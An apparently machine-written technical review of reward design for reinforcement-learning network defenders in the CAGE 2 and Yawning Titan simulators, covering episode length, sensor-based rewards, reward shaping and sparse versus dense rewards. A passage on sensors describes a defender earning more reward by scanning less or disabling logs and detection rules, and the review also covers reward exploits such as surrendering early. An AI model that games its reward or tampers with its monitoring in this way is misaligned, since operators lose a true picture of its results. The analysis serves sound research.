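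A survival bonus depends on a threshold, so it can be the same for very different outcomes. The reward in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* includes 100 points for reaching 500 steps without losing every host. A network with one clean host left gets the same bonus as a network that never had an intrusion, although the reward at each step still differs between the two.

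Yawning Titan has a partial remedy. Dstl's *Source code for yawning_titan.game_modes.components.rewards* includes an option that multiplies the reward for winning by the share of the network the defender still controls. If the reward were 100, a defender that kept one host in ten would receive 10. The option is off by default and the default end-of-game rewards are zero, so a researcher has to turn on the option and set a nonzero reward for winning.

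### What happens after the last step

Training counts rewards only until the episode ends, so the return does not include the effects of what the intruder does afterwards or the later benefits of a good repair. Hicks and colleagues warn that this biases defending agents towards short-term gains.

Suppose an intruder keeps returning through a flaw in a server. If the agent rebuilds the infected laptop each time, it loses an average of 1 point per step. Fixing the server solves the problem permanently but takes an important service offline, for a penalty of 40 points. The table compares the two responses over the three episode lengths that the CAGE 2 organisers used for scoring.

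| Length of episode | Keep rebuilding the laptop | Fix the server at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 30 steps | −30 | −40 |
| 50 steps | −50 | −40 |
| 100 steps | −100 | −40 |

In the shortest episode, the temporary repair earns the higher return. The penalties and the network are the same in all three cases, so the preference comes entirely from when the episode ends. Discounting can have the same effect in episodes with no fixed end. At a discount factor of 0.9, an endless series of 1-point penalties adds up to only 10 points, so a defender would never accept a 40-point penalty to prevent it.

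Intruders can benefit from a defender's short training horizon without knowing about it. Hicks and colleagues note that some state-backed groups get into a network months or years before they attack. Episodes of 100 steps are too short for a defender to learn the consequences of leaving a quiet intruder alone for that long. Hicks and colleagues recommend open-ended formulations for such problems and cite work by Hammar and Stadler, in which the defender decides at each moment whether to keep watching or to stop and intervene.

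Rewards can also go wrong when defeat ends the episode. If most steps carry a penalty, surviving longer lowers the defender's return. Suppose the defender loses 5 points for each step it holds off the intruder, the episode has 100 steps left, and winning adds 100 points while losing subtracts 100. Fighting on to victory then gives −500 + 100 = −400, whereas losing immediately gives −100, so the defender gets a higher return by surrendering.

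Acuto and colleagues used rules of this kind. Their intruder won by taking over 80% of the network, and their defender won by lasting 500 steps. The winner gained 100 points and the loser lost 100. When they tested defenders trained with PPO on a network of 100 hosts, the average score fell to about −2,000. Yet they report that games on larger networks lasted longer and that the defender won many of them, having slowed the intruder with fake hosts that carried a large points penalty. They do not separate the scores of won and lost games, so we can't tell from their results whether defenders would have scored better by surrendering, but a designer using similar rules should check.

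### Rewards from imperfect sensors

All the errors above can occur even when the reward is based on what the intruder is actually doing, which a simulator can track exactly. Nyberg and Johnson's defender sees alerts that may be false or missing, but its reward depends on which flags the intruder has actually captured. Defenders trained under 15 combinations of false and missed alerts had an average return of −50, compared with −73 for a rule that responds to every alert and −72 for random actions. This suggests that a defender can learn how much to trust unreliable alerts, at least when the reward reflects what really happened.

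A live network has no record of how many hosts are actually compromised. Bates and colleagues evaluate defenders with a score based on that number, but they intend the score only for simulators. In production, the defender can't see everything, and the intruder interferes with what the defender does see. A reward would have to be calculated from alerts, logs and user reports.

Simulators can also miss what happens between measurements. In the standard versions of Yawning Titan and CAGE 2, the intruder acts first in each step, then the defender acts, and then the program calculates the reward. If the intruder holds three hosts and the defender restores one before the step ends, the reward counts only two. If the intruder captures a host and the defender restores it within the same step, the reward omits the capture, although a real intruder might have copied the host's files in the meantime.

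#### Looking less

A hypothetical company trains its defender on a live network and deducts one point for each intrusion its sensors detect. The network has ten intrusions a month and the sensors catch 80% of them, so the defender loses 8 points. The defender also controls how often the sensors scan. If it scans less and detection falls to 20%, it loses only 2 points for the same ten intrusions.

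| | Frequent scans | Rare scans |
|---|---|---|
| Actual intrusions | 10 | 10 |
| Share detected | 80% | 20% |
| Reward | −8 | −2 |

The defender's return has improved by 6 points, so training favours scanning less, yet all ten intrusions remain.

If the company knew the detection rate, it could correct the score by dividing the number of detected intrusions by that rate. This gives 8 / 0.8 = 10 when the sensors catch 80% of intrusions and 2 / 0.2 = 10 when they catch 20%, so scanning less would no longer improve the score. The company could estimate the rate by planting harmless test intrusions and counting how many the sensors catch. However, the estimate would apply only to intrusions that resemble the tests, and a skilled intruder would try to make an attack look different.

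#### False and late alerts

False alerts can also distort the reward. Suppose a company has 200 hosts and each has a 1% chance of raising a false alert at any step. Even with no intruder, there will be an average of two false alerts per step. If the reward subtracts one point for each alert, the defender will lose an average of 200 points every 100 steps because of ordinary activity. The easiest way to reduce this loss is to isolate the machines that raise the most alerts, which may be the ones people use most.

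In the Swedish test-range trial by Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, the defenders received false alerts as observations, and training with them helped. Training doesn't offer the same protection when the reward is based on alerts, because disconnecting a healthy machine that triggers false alerts then increases the reward.

Alerts can also arrive too late. If an intruder breaks in at step 5 and the alert appears at step 25, the defender is penalised 20 steps after whatever it did to allow the break-in. At a discount factor of 0.9, only 12% of the penalty counts towards that earlier decision. At 0.99, 82% does, but the training algorithm still has to determine which of the 20 intervening actions mattered. If the episode ends at step 20, the defender never receives the penalty.

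Hicks and colleagues point out that defensive actions such as scanning, isolating and restoring may take anything from seconds to minutes and may overlap, while the usual training set-up treats every step as equally long. A restore then carries the same 1-point penalty whether the interruption lasts two minutes or half an hour. They recommend representing durations and delays explicitly in the simulator.

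#### Tampering with the signal

A defender can tamper with the information behind its reward even without an explicit "disable sensor" action. Isolating a host may prevent its logs from reaching the monitoring server. Restoring a host may wipe its log before anyone has analysed it. A defender allowed to adjust detection rules, perhaps to reduce false alerts, could switch off the rules that generate its penalties.

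Some of these actions would be good security practice in other circumstances, so tampering is hard to recognise from a list of actions. To check whether intrusions fell when the alerts did, the company would need a second measurement that the defender cannot influence, such as readings from separate sensors on the network links.

Experiments in the main cyber gyms provide little evidence of how often defenders would learn to tamper with the way their reward is measured. Yawning Titan and CAGE 2 compute rewards directly from the simulator's record, and the defender has no action that changes how the program reads that record. A policy trained there can exploit a badly written reward formula, but it has no opportunity to learn to exploit a poorly protected sensor.

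An intruder can delete logs to stay hidden, or trigger alerts on healthy machines so that the defender disrupts the network by isolating them. Hicks and colleagues mention FARLAND, an early simulator in which the attacker could manipulate the defender's observations as well as break into hosts.

Manipulating the reward only affects a defender that is still learning, whereas manipulating observations also affects one whose training has ended. An intruder on a network with a continually learning defender could raise a burst of alerts every time the defender restored a particular server. The defender would lose points after each restore and gradually stop restoring that server, and the intruder could then compromise it. Freezing the policy before deployment prevents this attack, but the defender then can't adapt to new threats without retraining.

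### How common are reward errors?

McFadden and colleagues provide the broadest survey of problems in this research, although they did not set out to count bad rewards. Their searches in April and December 2025 found 1,603 papers on cybersecurity and deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks. They kept 363 that appeared in well-regarded venues or attracted many citations, then narrowed these to 66 that applied deep reinforcement learning directly to a security problem.

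Two reviewers independently checked each paper for 11 common pitfalls. They agreed on 81.5% of their ratings and settled the rest by discussion, choosing the milder rating when the evidence was ambiguous. Every paper had at least two of the pitfalls. The reviewers judged that 17 papers modelled their problem incorrectly and another 6 had minor modelling errors. In 10 papers, the reward function was unclear.

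The figure of 17 includes many errors unrelated to rewards. The reviewers counted a paper as incorrect if its states, actions, rewards or transitions (the rules for how one state leads to the next) did not match the security problem, and they attribute most of the errors to states and transitions. One typical mistake is to treat unrelated samples as a sequence, as though classifying one file changed which file came next. The review does not count misaligned rewards separately.

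Errors in how an agent's state is described can matter even when the reward is right. McFadden and colleagues retrained a tool that searches for flaws in websites, after changing its state description so that it could tell similar web-page elements apart. They did not change the reward. The share of vulnerabilities the tool found rose from 75.2% to 85.3%, but the uncertainty ranges overlap considerably, so the size of the improvement is doubtful.

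Some rewards are described unclearly, though the formula in the code may be sensible. For example, *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes its reward at each step as the ratio of compromised to non-compromised hosts. Taken literally, this would reward the defender more as it lost hosts, so the intended ratio is presumably the other way round. Benchmark descriptions can have similar gaps, such as the unlisted penalty for restoring a host in CAGE 4. Readers can't check a reward for any of the errors above unless they know exactly what it is.

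Only 7 of the 66 papers reviewed deal with autonomous network defence. The rest cover subjects such as malware, intrusion detection and penetration testing, and the review excludes systems with several learning agents. The review shares several authors with the workshop paper by Hicks and colleagues and the work by Bates and colleagues, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups.

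### Observed and imagined failures

Discussions of reward errors often rely on hypothetical defenders. McFadden and colleagues describe one that locks every account on the network because of a misaligned reward, but they offer it as an illustration, not as a finding from any of the 66 papers. Nyberg and Johnson likewise considered a hypothetical defender that shuts off an entire system when they were writing their reward. These examples are useful for testing a reward formula before training, but they are not evidence of how often training produces such behaviour.

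Some defenders have overreacted, but this can happen without a bad reward. The downtime in the Swedish trial, for instance, probably had more to do with the training data than with the reward.

Nyberg and Johnson describe another way a defender can overreact. Their defender samples its actions from the probabilities in its policy, and it can't switch a defence off again. If it has a 1% chance of switching on an unnecessary defence at each step, it has about a 12% chance of doing so at least once in 13 steps, the average length of an episode in their first experiment. Over 100 steps the chance is 63%. A defender could eventually switch on everything even if the attacker did nothing, and the reward would penalise it throughout. They suggest ignoring very unlikely actions or always taking the most likely one, neither of which changes the reward.

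Isolated hosts or idle steps alone do not show that a defender is hacking its reward, because isolating a host can be the right response to an attack and doing nothing is usually right when the network is quiet.

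## What does the reward of the CAGE 2 benchmark teach a defender?

In *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search*, Hammar, Dhir and Stadler (2024) call CAGE 2 the most popular benchmark in autonomous cyber defence and count more than 30 methods tested on it. Bates and colleagues recorded where on the network their defenders acted, so we can compare the penalties in the reward with the behaviour that training produced.

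### The network and the attacker's route

The simulated network supports a factory. Its 13 hosts are in three subnets, which are sections of a network separated by firewalls. The user subnet has five workstations. The enterprise subnet has three servers that support the workstations, plus a machine for the defender. The operational subnet has three hosts and the operational server, which is the attacker's target.

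Every episode begins with the attacker in control of one workstation, User 0, and the defender can never remove it from there. To reach the operational server, the attacker must get through the user subnet and then the enterprise subnet. On each host it scans for weaknesses and then exploits one. An exploit usually gives it ordinary user access, and a further action, which never fails, raises this to administrator access. Once the attacker has administrator access on the operational server, it can "impact" the server, which disrupts the factory's operations.

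The defender can expel the attacker from a host with the remove action or by restoring the host. The remove action carries no penalty but works only before the attacker becomes an administrator. Restoring also works afterwards but carries a points penalty.

### The penalties

*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, by the competition's organisers, gives the reward at each step as

R = −0.1 × (H − 1) − S − B − 10 × I

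H is the number of workstations and operational hosts on which the attacker is an administrator. The formula subtracts 1 from H because the defender can't do anything about User 0. S is the same count for the enterprise servers and the operational server. B is 1 if the defender restored a host on this step, and I is 1 if the attacker impacted the operational server. The best possible score is zero.

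For example, suppose the attacker controls User 0, two other workstations and one enterprise server while the defender restores a host elsewhere. The reward for that step is −0.2 − 1 − 1 = −2.2.

| Event | Points | Equivalent time with one compromised workstation |
|---|---|---|
| Workstation or operational host compromised | −0.1 per step | 1 step |
| Enterprise server or operational server compromised | −1 per step | 10 steps |
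| Any host restored | −1 | 10 steps |
| Operational server impacted | −10 | 100 steps |

The organisers' formula does not penalise the defender when an intruder has ordinary user access, although on a real network the intruder could read that user's files.

### When is a restore worth its penalty?

A defender loses as much reward for restoring a workstation as for leaving it compromised for ten steps. If nothing else depended on that workstation, restoring it would be worthwhile only if it then stayed clean for more than ten steps, compared with more than one step for an enterprise server.

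Restoring a workstation saves even fewer points when the attacker is persistent. In the model by Hammar and colleagues, a restored host returns to a state in which the attacker has already scanned it, so the attacker can regain administrator access with two actions, an exploit and an escalation. If the attacker starts immediately, restoring a workstation avoids at most two steps of penalties, saving 0.2 points, but incurs a penalty of 1. Restoring an enterprise server saves up to 2 points for the same penalty.

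These sums leave out the attacker's later moves. The attacker needs the workstations to reach the servers, so restoring a workstation can also prevent larger losses later. Bates and colleagues trained their defenders with a discount factor of 0.99, at which a 10-point penalty ten steps away still counts for about 9 points. Restoring a workstation is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that penalty by at least about 11 percentage points. At a discount factor of 0.9, it would have to lower the chance by about 29 percentage points.

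A defender that looks far enough ahead might therefore restore workstations often, but it has to learn by trial and error that doing so helps protect the server. Every restore brings an immediate 1-point penalty. The benefit is harder to detect, because it is an attack that doesn't happen, and a defender in early training may lose the server for many other reasons. Restoring an enterprise server gives a much clearer signal, because it immediately stops a recurring 1-point penalty.

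### Four sources of bias

Bates and colleagues list four ways in which these penalties could bias a defender.

1. **Hosts in the same subnet carry the same penalty, although some are more dangerous to lose.** In the simulator's documentation, as indexed by Ecosyste.ms, the attacker can move from two of the workstations to the server Enterprise 0. It reaches the operational server from Enterprise 2. Losing Enterprise 2 costs no more than losing any other enterprise server.
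2. **The operational server carries the same penalty as an enterprise server.** Both cost 1 point per step, even though an attacker on the operational server is one action away from a 10-point impact.
3. **An operational host carries the same penalty as a workstation.** Both cost 0.1 points per step, although the operational host is closer to the target. This would matter against an attacker that used the operational hosts as a route to the server.
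4. **Restoring a workstation costs as much as ten steps of compromise.** Bates and colleagues expect this to push defenders towards restoring only the more heavily weighted servers, which leaves the attacker with the workstations it needs for its next move.

The equal penalties for hosts of unequal importance need not mislead a perfectly trained defender. Its return includes the 10-point penalty for an impact, so it could learn that losing Enterprise 2 tends to lead to that penalty. In practice, the equal penalties still affect which policies training finds, because they determine which mistakes a defender learns about quickly. The penalty for restoring is harder to overcome through training, because it applies however well the defender foresees the consequences and it changes which policy has the highest return.

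### What the defenders learned

Bates and colleagues trained defenders in MiniCAGE, a faster rewrite of CAGE 2, to see how they behave under this reward. In *CybORG++*, Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) describe several bugs in the original, including that only some kinds of exploit reliably triggered the penalty and that the defender's observations missed some intrusions. They checked the rewrite by running three simple defenders against two attackers in both versions, and the total rewards matched closely.

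Bates and colleagues used the B-line attacker, which already knows part of the network's layout and takes the shortest route to the operational server. They trained 25 defenders with PPO on CAGE 2's own reward (the stock reward) and another 25 on a much simpler one called sparse positive. Sparse positive gives 1 point for each step on which no host is compromised and the attacker is still confined to the user subnet. It gives 0 otherwise, and no action carries a penalty. The table shows averages per 100-step episode.

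| | Stock reward | Sparse positive reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Restores** | **85.58** | **66.33** |
| Workstations | 16.31 | 62.93 |
| Enterprise servers | 57.36 | 3.01 |
| Operational server | 11.91 | 0.38 |
| **Administrator access gained by the attacker** | | |
| Workstations | 4.20 | 20.64 |
| Enterprise servers | 21.80 | 1.31 |
| Operational server | 8.12 | 0.33 |
| **Impacts on the operational server** | **0.03** | **0.28** |

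The defenders trained on the stock reward mostly fought the attacker in the enterprise subnet, while those trained on the sparse positive reward mostly kept it among the workstations. We would expect this difference from the two formulas. The stock reward's penalty for losing a workstation is a tenth of its penalty for losing a server. Under the sparse positive reward, a defender gets no point if it loses any host, so it makes sense to stop the attacker at the first host it takes.

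More surprisingly, defenders that lost a point for every restore used the action more often than defenders that lost nothing for it, on about six steps in seven compared with two in three. The penalty evidently did not make restoring rare. A defender that keeps the attacker from advancing may need fewer restores, but the experiment changed the whole reward at once, so it can't isolate the effect of any one penalty. Training on the stock reward with only the restore penalty changed would test the fourth bias directly.

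Neither defence would be tolerable for the people using the network. If the restores were spread evenly, the defenders trained on the stock reward would rebuild each enterprise server about once every five steps, and the others would rebuild each workstation about once every eight steps.

### Which defence is better?

Bates and colleagues consider the defence learned from the sparse positive reward closer to the goals of network security. Against this defence, the attacker gained administrator access less often overall, 22.28 times per episode compared with 34.12, and more than 90% of the time it was on a workstation. Workstations have the fewest privileges on the network, and losing one does the least damage to operations.

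An owner who cares most about keeping the operational server running could reasonably disagree. In 100 episodes, the attacker impacted that server about 3 times against the defenders trained on the stock reward and about 28 times against the others. If an impact stops a production line or damages equipment, that difference could outweigh many compromised enterprise servers.

However, the case for the stock reward depends on what the owner fears. The attacker gained administrator access to the operational server 8.12 times per episode against defenders trained on the stock reward, compared with 0.33 times against the others. The stock-reward defenders usually expelled the attacker before it could cause an impact, but a real intruder might have stolen data or installed something before then. Their restores also interrupted the server about 12 times per episode. An owner worried about theft,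 or about any interruption, might prefer the defenders that keep the attacker among the workstations.

The standard CAGE 2 reward penalises an impact ten times as heavily as a restore or a step with the operational server compromised.

### Different defences, nearly the same score

Bates and colleagues then scored all their defenders with the stock reward, including defenders trained on two further sparse rewards. The sparse negative reward's only term is a one-point deduction when the attacker impacts the operational server. The sparse positive-negative reward combines that deduction with the point for a clean network. The table gives scores per step, where higher (closer to zero) is better, and access and impact figures per episode.

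| Trained on | Mean stock score | Median stock score | Administrator access to enterprise servers | Impacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock reward | −0.99 | −1.09 | 21.80 | 0.03 |
| Sparse positive-negative | −1.01 | −0.96 | 2.72 | 2.56 |
| Sparse positive | −1.37 | −0.97 | 1.31 | 0.28 |
| Sparse negative | −2.25 | −2.04 | 2.25 | 4.93 |

The average scores of defenders trained on the stock reward and those trained on the sparse positive-negative reward differ by only 0.02 points per step. Yet the stock-reward defenders let the attacker into the enterprise servers eight times as often, while the sparse-reward defenders suffered about 85 times as many impacts. Most network owners would prefer one of these defences to the other, but the mean score alone gives them almost no basis for choosing.

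Applying CAGE 2's default penalties to the published counts does not reproduce the published scores, so the counts can't show which losses cancelled out. The comparison of average scores doesn't depend on how the losses break down.

The order reverses when the groups are compared by median score. Defenders trained on either of the rewards that include a point for a clean network then do slightly better on the stock reward than defenders trained on the stock reward itself. The gap between the sparse positive group's mean and median suggests that a minority of very bad results pulls its mean down, and the worst 5% of its results were worse than the stock group's.

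Similar scores are not always a warning sign. The organisers of CAGE 2 found that the three best entries scored about the same with very different methods. One mostly analysed hosts and removed intruders, while the other two relied on decoys. Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, examined the first- and third-placed entries and found that the attacker's intrusions followed similar patterns against both. Those two defenders had reached a similar result by different means, whereas in the experiment by Bates and colleagues the results themselves differed.

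### Poor training or a real trade-off?

The defenders trained on sparse positive rewards were much better at keeping the attacker out of the enterprise subnet than those trained on the stock reward, yet they let it impact the operational server more often. This is puzzling because the attacker has to go through that subnet to reach the server.

Bates and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is poor exploration, which more careful training might solve. This is plausible because a defender that usually stops the attacker among the workstations gets little practice against an intruder near the operational server. The other is that sacrificing the enterprise servers is the best way to protect the operational server, because it keeps the attacker stuck close to its target. Bates and colleagues think such a defence would be untenable on a real network.

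The results for the sparse negative reward are evidence of poor training. That reward depended only on preventing impacts, but defenders trained on it suffered the most impacts, at 4.93 per episode. Training failed to find a far better policy that was available, since defenders trained on the stock reward had the same actions and suffered almost no impacts. The sparse positive-negative reward also penalises impacts, but defenders trained on it suffered more of them than defenders whose reward ignored impacts, so adding the penalty was not enough to make training find a good defence of the server.

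There may still be a real trade-off. The sparse positive reward is zero whether the attacker holds one workstation or is disrupting the factory, so once the attacker has broken through, a defender trained on it has no direct reason to save the operational server first. Even a perfectly trained defender might allow more impacts than a policy designed only to prevent them.

#### The stock-trained defenders were also far from the best

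Scores from other work suggest that the defenders trained on the stock reward fell well short of its optimum, so their behaviour may not show exactly what the reward favours. They averaged −0.99 per step, or −99 over 100 steps. In the organisers' results for the same attacker and episode length, the best entry averaged about −11 and the weakest about −54. A simple restore rule supplied by the organisers scored −184, according to *Beyond CAGE* (2022).

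Hammar and colleagues reached about −13 with a very different method. Their program plans each action by simulating possible futures, using a model of how the parts of the network affect each other. They prove that it converges on the best policy if its search time is unlimited and its other calculations are exact. With 15 to 30 seconds of search per action, it performed about as well as the competition winner. The proof doesn't show that −13 is the optimum, and at least one competition entry did slightly better.

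The best known policies for the stock reward do not restore hosts constantly or give up the enterprise servers for long periods. This follows from their scores, because every term in the reward is a deduction. A defender with a mean score of −13 can, on average, restore at most 13 hosts per episode or leave the attacker as administrator of a single enterprise server for at most 13 steps.

The comparison has limits. The competition used the original simulator, in which some exploits did not trigger the penalty, and this could have made the scores look better. But Emerson and colleagues found a close match between the two versions, so the simulator is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 80 points. The training also differed. Bates and colleagues used default settings for PPO, while the competition entrants designed and tuned their defenders for this task. The winner's training took 2,000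 minutes on the hardware Hammar and colleagues used.

#### What remains when training improves

The competition entries help separate the effects of the reward from those of weak training. Claypoole and colleagues found that the B-line attacker's intrusions were concentrated in the enterprise subnet even against two of the strongest entries. The results with the sparse positive reward show that a defender can hold the same attacker among the workstations, so the attacker's script alone doesn't explain this concentration. The low penalty for losing a workstation is a likely cause. Poor training is the more likely explanation for constant restoring, which disappears in the strong entries.

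Even the strong entries restored hosts needlessly. They usually restored an enterprise server as soon as the attacker broke into it. In 65–70% of all restores, the attacker had only ordinary user access, so the remove action would have worked without a penalty.

A defender can't always tell which kind of access the attacker has, so restoring may be a sensible precaution. Suppose removal fails one time in three, and each failure leaves the server compromised for one step before the defender restores it. A defender that tries removal first then loses about 0.67 points on average, compared with 1 point for restoring immediately. But a failed removal also gives the attacker an extra step near its target. If that step raised the average chance of an impact by more than about 3 percentage points, restoring immediately would be better.

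The winning entry also made many pointless removes, which the stock reward did not penalise. About 56% of its actions were removes, but only 0.26% were removes on a host where the attacker had ordinary user access. Almost all the other removes achieved nothing, and on a real network each one could stop a legitimate program.

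## Are simple, sparse rewards closer to the goal than detailed ones?

The fewer terms a reward has, the fewer penalties its designer can get wrong. In CAGE 2, defenders rewarded only for a clean network kept the attacker further from the servers than those trained with the detailed stock reward. Bates and colleagues recommend sparse rewards by default, based on that result and a much larger set of experiments in Yawning Titan. Some of their evidence is strong, but much of it is about how easily a defender learns from a reward, not how well the reward expresses the goal.

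### Why designers add detail

An agent that learns by trial and error must receive a reward before it can learn from it. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) points out that a learner acting at random may never complete a complicated task, and so may never receive the reward for completing it. Suppose a defender with 36 actions earns its first point only after choosing three particular actions in a row. Choosing at random, it would succeed about once in 47,000 attempts. If it needed five particular actions in a row, it would succeed about once in 60 million.

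Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. Parr compares it to teaching a dog to fetch slippers by first rewarding it for going into the closet. Sparse rewards remain a problem despite better algorithms. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) counts them, along with delayed rewards, among the main obstacles to efficient training.

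An agent can learn to pursue the added rewards instead of the task. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around its starting point, because part of every lap counted as progress.

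The same thing can happen on a network. Suppose the defender loses 1 point for each step that ends with a host compromised, and the designer adds a 3-point bonus for cleaning a compromised host. A defender that keeps the host clean throughout scores 0, while one that lets the attacker in on one step and removes it on the next scores −1 + 3 = +2 every two steps, or 100 points over a 100-step episode. The bonus was meant to encourage cleaning, but it also rewards the defender for allowing repeated intrusions.

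### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that prevents this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. When the network moves from state s to state s′, the agent receives an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

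where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains points for moving to a better state and loses them again if it moves back.

In the example above, suppose a clean host has a potential of 3, a compromised host has a potential of 0, and there is no discounting. Cleaning the host still adds 3 points, but its compromise now subtracts 3. The cycle of intrusion and repair therefore earns a total of −1, the same as without shaping, and keeping the host clean is again the better policy.

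The cancellation works for any sequence of states. Over three steps, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For an episode of T steps, *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the general result as

G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

where G is the original return and G′ the return with shaping. The agent can't influence the starting state, so Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. If the episode never ends and γ is below 1, the other term shrinks to zero. Shaping then changes the return of every policy by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best.

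Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward without this form can change the best policy in some environment. A designer who uses one therefore needs to know more about the environment to be sure the reward is harmless.

Episodes in cyber gyms end, usually after a fixed number of steps, so the last potential matters. At a discount factor of 0.99, 37% of it remains after 100 steps. Suppose restoring a workstation on the final step incurs a penalty of 1 point and avoids a loss of 0.1. Restoring it isn't worthwhile, but a potential of 3 for a clean workstation would make it worthwhile, even though nothing happens afterwards. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes a fix by Grześ that sets the potential to zero at the end of every episode. The final step then subtracts whatever potential the agent still holds.

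The method's usefulness in network defence is less clear. Bates and colleagues regard it as an open question whether anyone can construct a suitable potential when the defender sees only part of the network. Partial visibility need not rule the method out mathematically. The sum above does not depend on what the defender can see, and *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) credits Eck and colleagues with extending the method to partially observable problems in 2016. A simulator could calculate the potential from its own record of the network. The difficulty is choosing a potential that helps. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the best return achievable from each state, but a designer who knew that would already have solved the problem. Parr adds that a badly chosen potential can slow learning, although it leaves the best policy unchanged.

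The guarantee also applies only to the reward the designer started with, so potential-based shaping can make that reward easier to learn from but can't correct it. In the three-host example, isolating the whole network would still earn the highest proxy return under any correctly added potential.

The penalties in the main cyber gyms do not have this form. In CAGE 2, for example, the defender never gets back the point it loses for a restore, so the size of that penalty has to be right.

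### An early study in CAGE 2

The first study of reward shaping in CAGE 2 was inconclusive. In *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023) retrained the winning competition entry with altered rewards, 15 times for each version. They tested the retrained agents against the B-line attacker and the Meander attacker, which explores each subnet thoroughly before moving on. The table gives the average score over 100 steps under the original reward, where closer to zero is better.

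| Change to the reward | B-line | Meander |
|---|---|---|
| None | −16.0 | −17.0 |
| All penalties divided by 10 | −15.9 | −43.7 |
| All penalties multiplied by 10 | −16.1 | −17.2 |
| All but the smallest penalty multiplied by 10 | −15.7 | −42.2 |
| +0.1 on steps with no penalty | −15.5 | −17.0 |
| +1 on steps with no penalty | −15.8 | −17.2 |
| Bonus for reaching unfamiliar states | −18.1 | −19.0 |

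None of the changes improved the results by much, and two made them much worse against the Meander attacker. One of these two divided every penalty by 10, and the result fell from −17.0 to −43.7. Dividing by 10 shrinks every return by the same factor, so it can't change which policy is best. The drop must therefore have come from the training process, which worked badly with very small numbers.

The study scored every defender with the original CAGE 2 reward, so it could not have revealed a fault in that reward. It also called the reward sparse, apparently because most steps bring no large penalty. Bates and colleagues later called the same reward dense because it assigns a value to many states and actions. A reward that is sparse in this later sense may still arrive often. For example, a defender rewarded only for a clean network earns a point on every step if it keeps the network clean.

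### A score that doesn't depend on the reward

To compare defenders trained on different rewards, Bates and colleagues needed a measure outside all of them. Their ground-truth score for a step is

score = max(compromised hosts during the step, compromised hosts at its end),

averaged over the episode. Lower is better. The score therefore includes intrusions that the defender reverses within the step, which ordinary rewards miss.

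In the Yawning Titan experiments, defenders trained to keep the network clean earned a perfect 100 points per 100-step episode when the attacker moved first. But their ground-truth score was 0.9, which means the attacker took over a host on about 90 of the 100 steps and lost it each time before the reward was calculated.

An average can hide rare disasters, so Bates and colleagues also report the average of the worst 5% of results, a measure called conditional value at risk in finance. Suppose the defender loses an average of one host in 95 of 100 test results and an average of ten in the other five. The overall average of 1.45 hosts looks acceptable, but the average of the worst 5% is 10.

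### Five rewards in Yawning Titan

*Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) compared three rewards under two orders of play. The same researchers' 2026 paper tested five rewards, three orders of play, a second learning algorithm and a second simulator. It repeats many of the 2025 figures unchanged, so the two papers do not count as separate confirmations.

Bates and colleagues reduced Yawning Titan to a chain of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 hosts. The attacker always entered at the same host and spread along the chain. It attacked on 90% of steps, and its attacks never failed. The defender could scan the network, restore a host or, in some experiments, place a decoy. The attacker always moved first, the defender always moved first, or the order varied between steps, which sometimes let the attacker move twice before the defender could respond. For each combination, they trained 25 defenders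 from scratch and tested them over 1,000 episodes.

The table shows the results for PPO with decoys available, averaged over all network sizes and orders of play.

| Reward | Points per step | Compromised hosts (95% interval) | Worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive-negative | +1 if no host is compromised, −1 if all are | 2.00 (1.38–2.63) | 2.16 |
| Sparse positive | +1 if no host is compromised | 2.69 (2.02–3.36) | 2.87 |
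| Complex dense negative | −1 per compromised host, −0.5 per restore, −0.25 per decoy | 6.21 (5.10–7.32) | 6.52 |
| Dense negative | −1 per compromised host | 6.29 (5.14–7.44) | 6.60 |
| Sparse negative | −1 if all hosts are compromised | 10.29 (9.10–11.47) | 10.90 |

Defenders trained on the two best sparse rewards lost fewer than half as many hosts as those trained on either dense reward. The complex dense reward is a simplified version of the rewards in popular cyber gyms, so the comparison is relevant to how researchers usually train defenders.

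The largest network accounts for more than half of each average, and the gap is much narrower in small networks. With two hosts, the scores were 0.60 for sparse positive, 0.92 for sparse positive-negative and 0.98 for dense negative. The same rewards scored 1.87, 0.69 and 8.19 with 20 hosts, and 9.75, 6.58 and 17.78 with 50. The paper's breakdown by size contains an impossible figure for the complex dense reward, 8.73 compromised hosts in a network of five. The overall average of 6.21 implies that the correct figure is about 1.65, so the error probably does not affect the table above.

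The most convincing result is how consistently the two best sparse rewards produced optimal defenders. In the 50-host network with decoys and the attacker moving first, all 25 defenders trained on each of these rewards reached the optimum, while none of the 50 trained on dense rewards did. When the defender moved first, 23 of the 25 defenders trained on one sparse reward and 24 of the 25 trained on the other reached it, and again none of those trained on dense rewards did.

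Bates and colleagues also report that scores fluctuated far less during training with sparse rewards. This finding is harder to interpret because they measure fluctuation using each defender's own reward. Dense rewards run to hundreds of points per episode, while sparse rewards stay within 100, so part of the difference may only reflect the larger scale of dense rewards.

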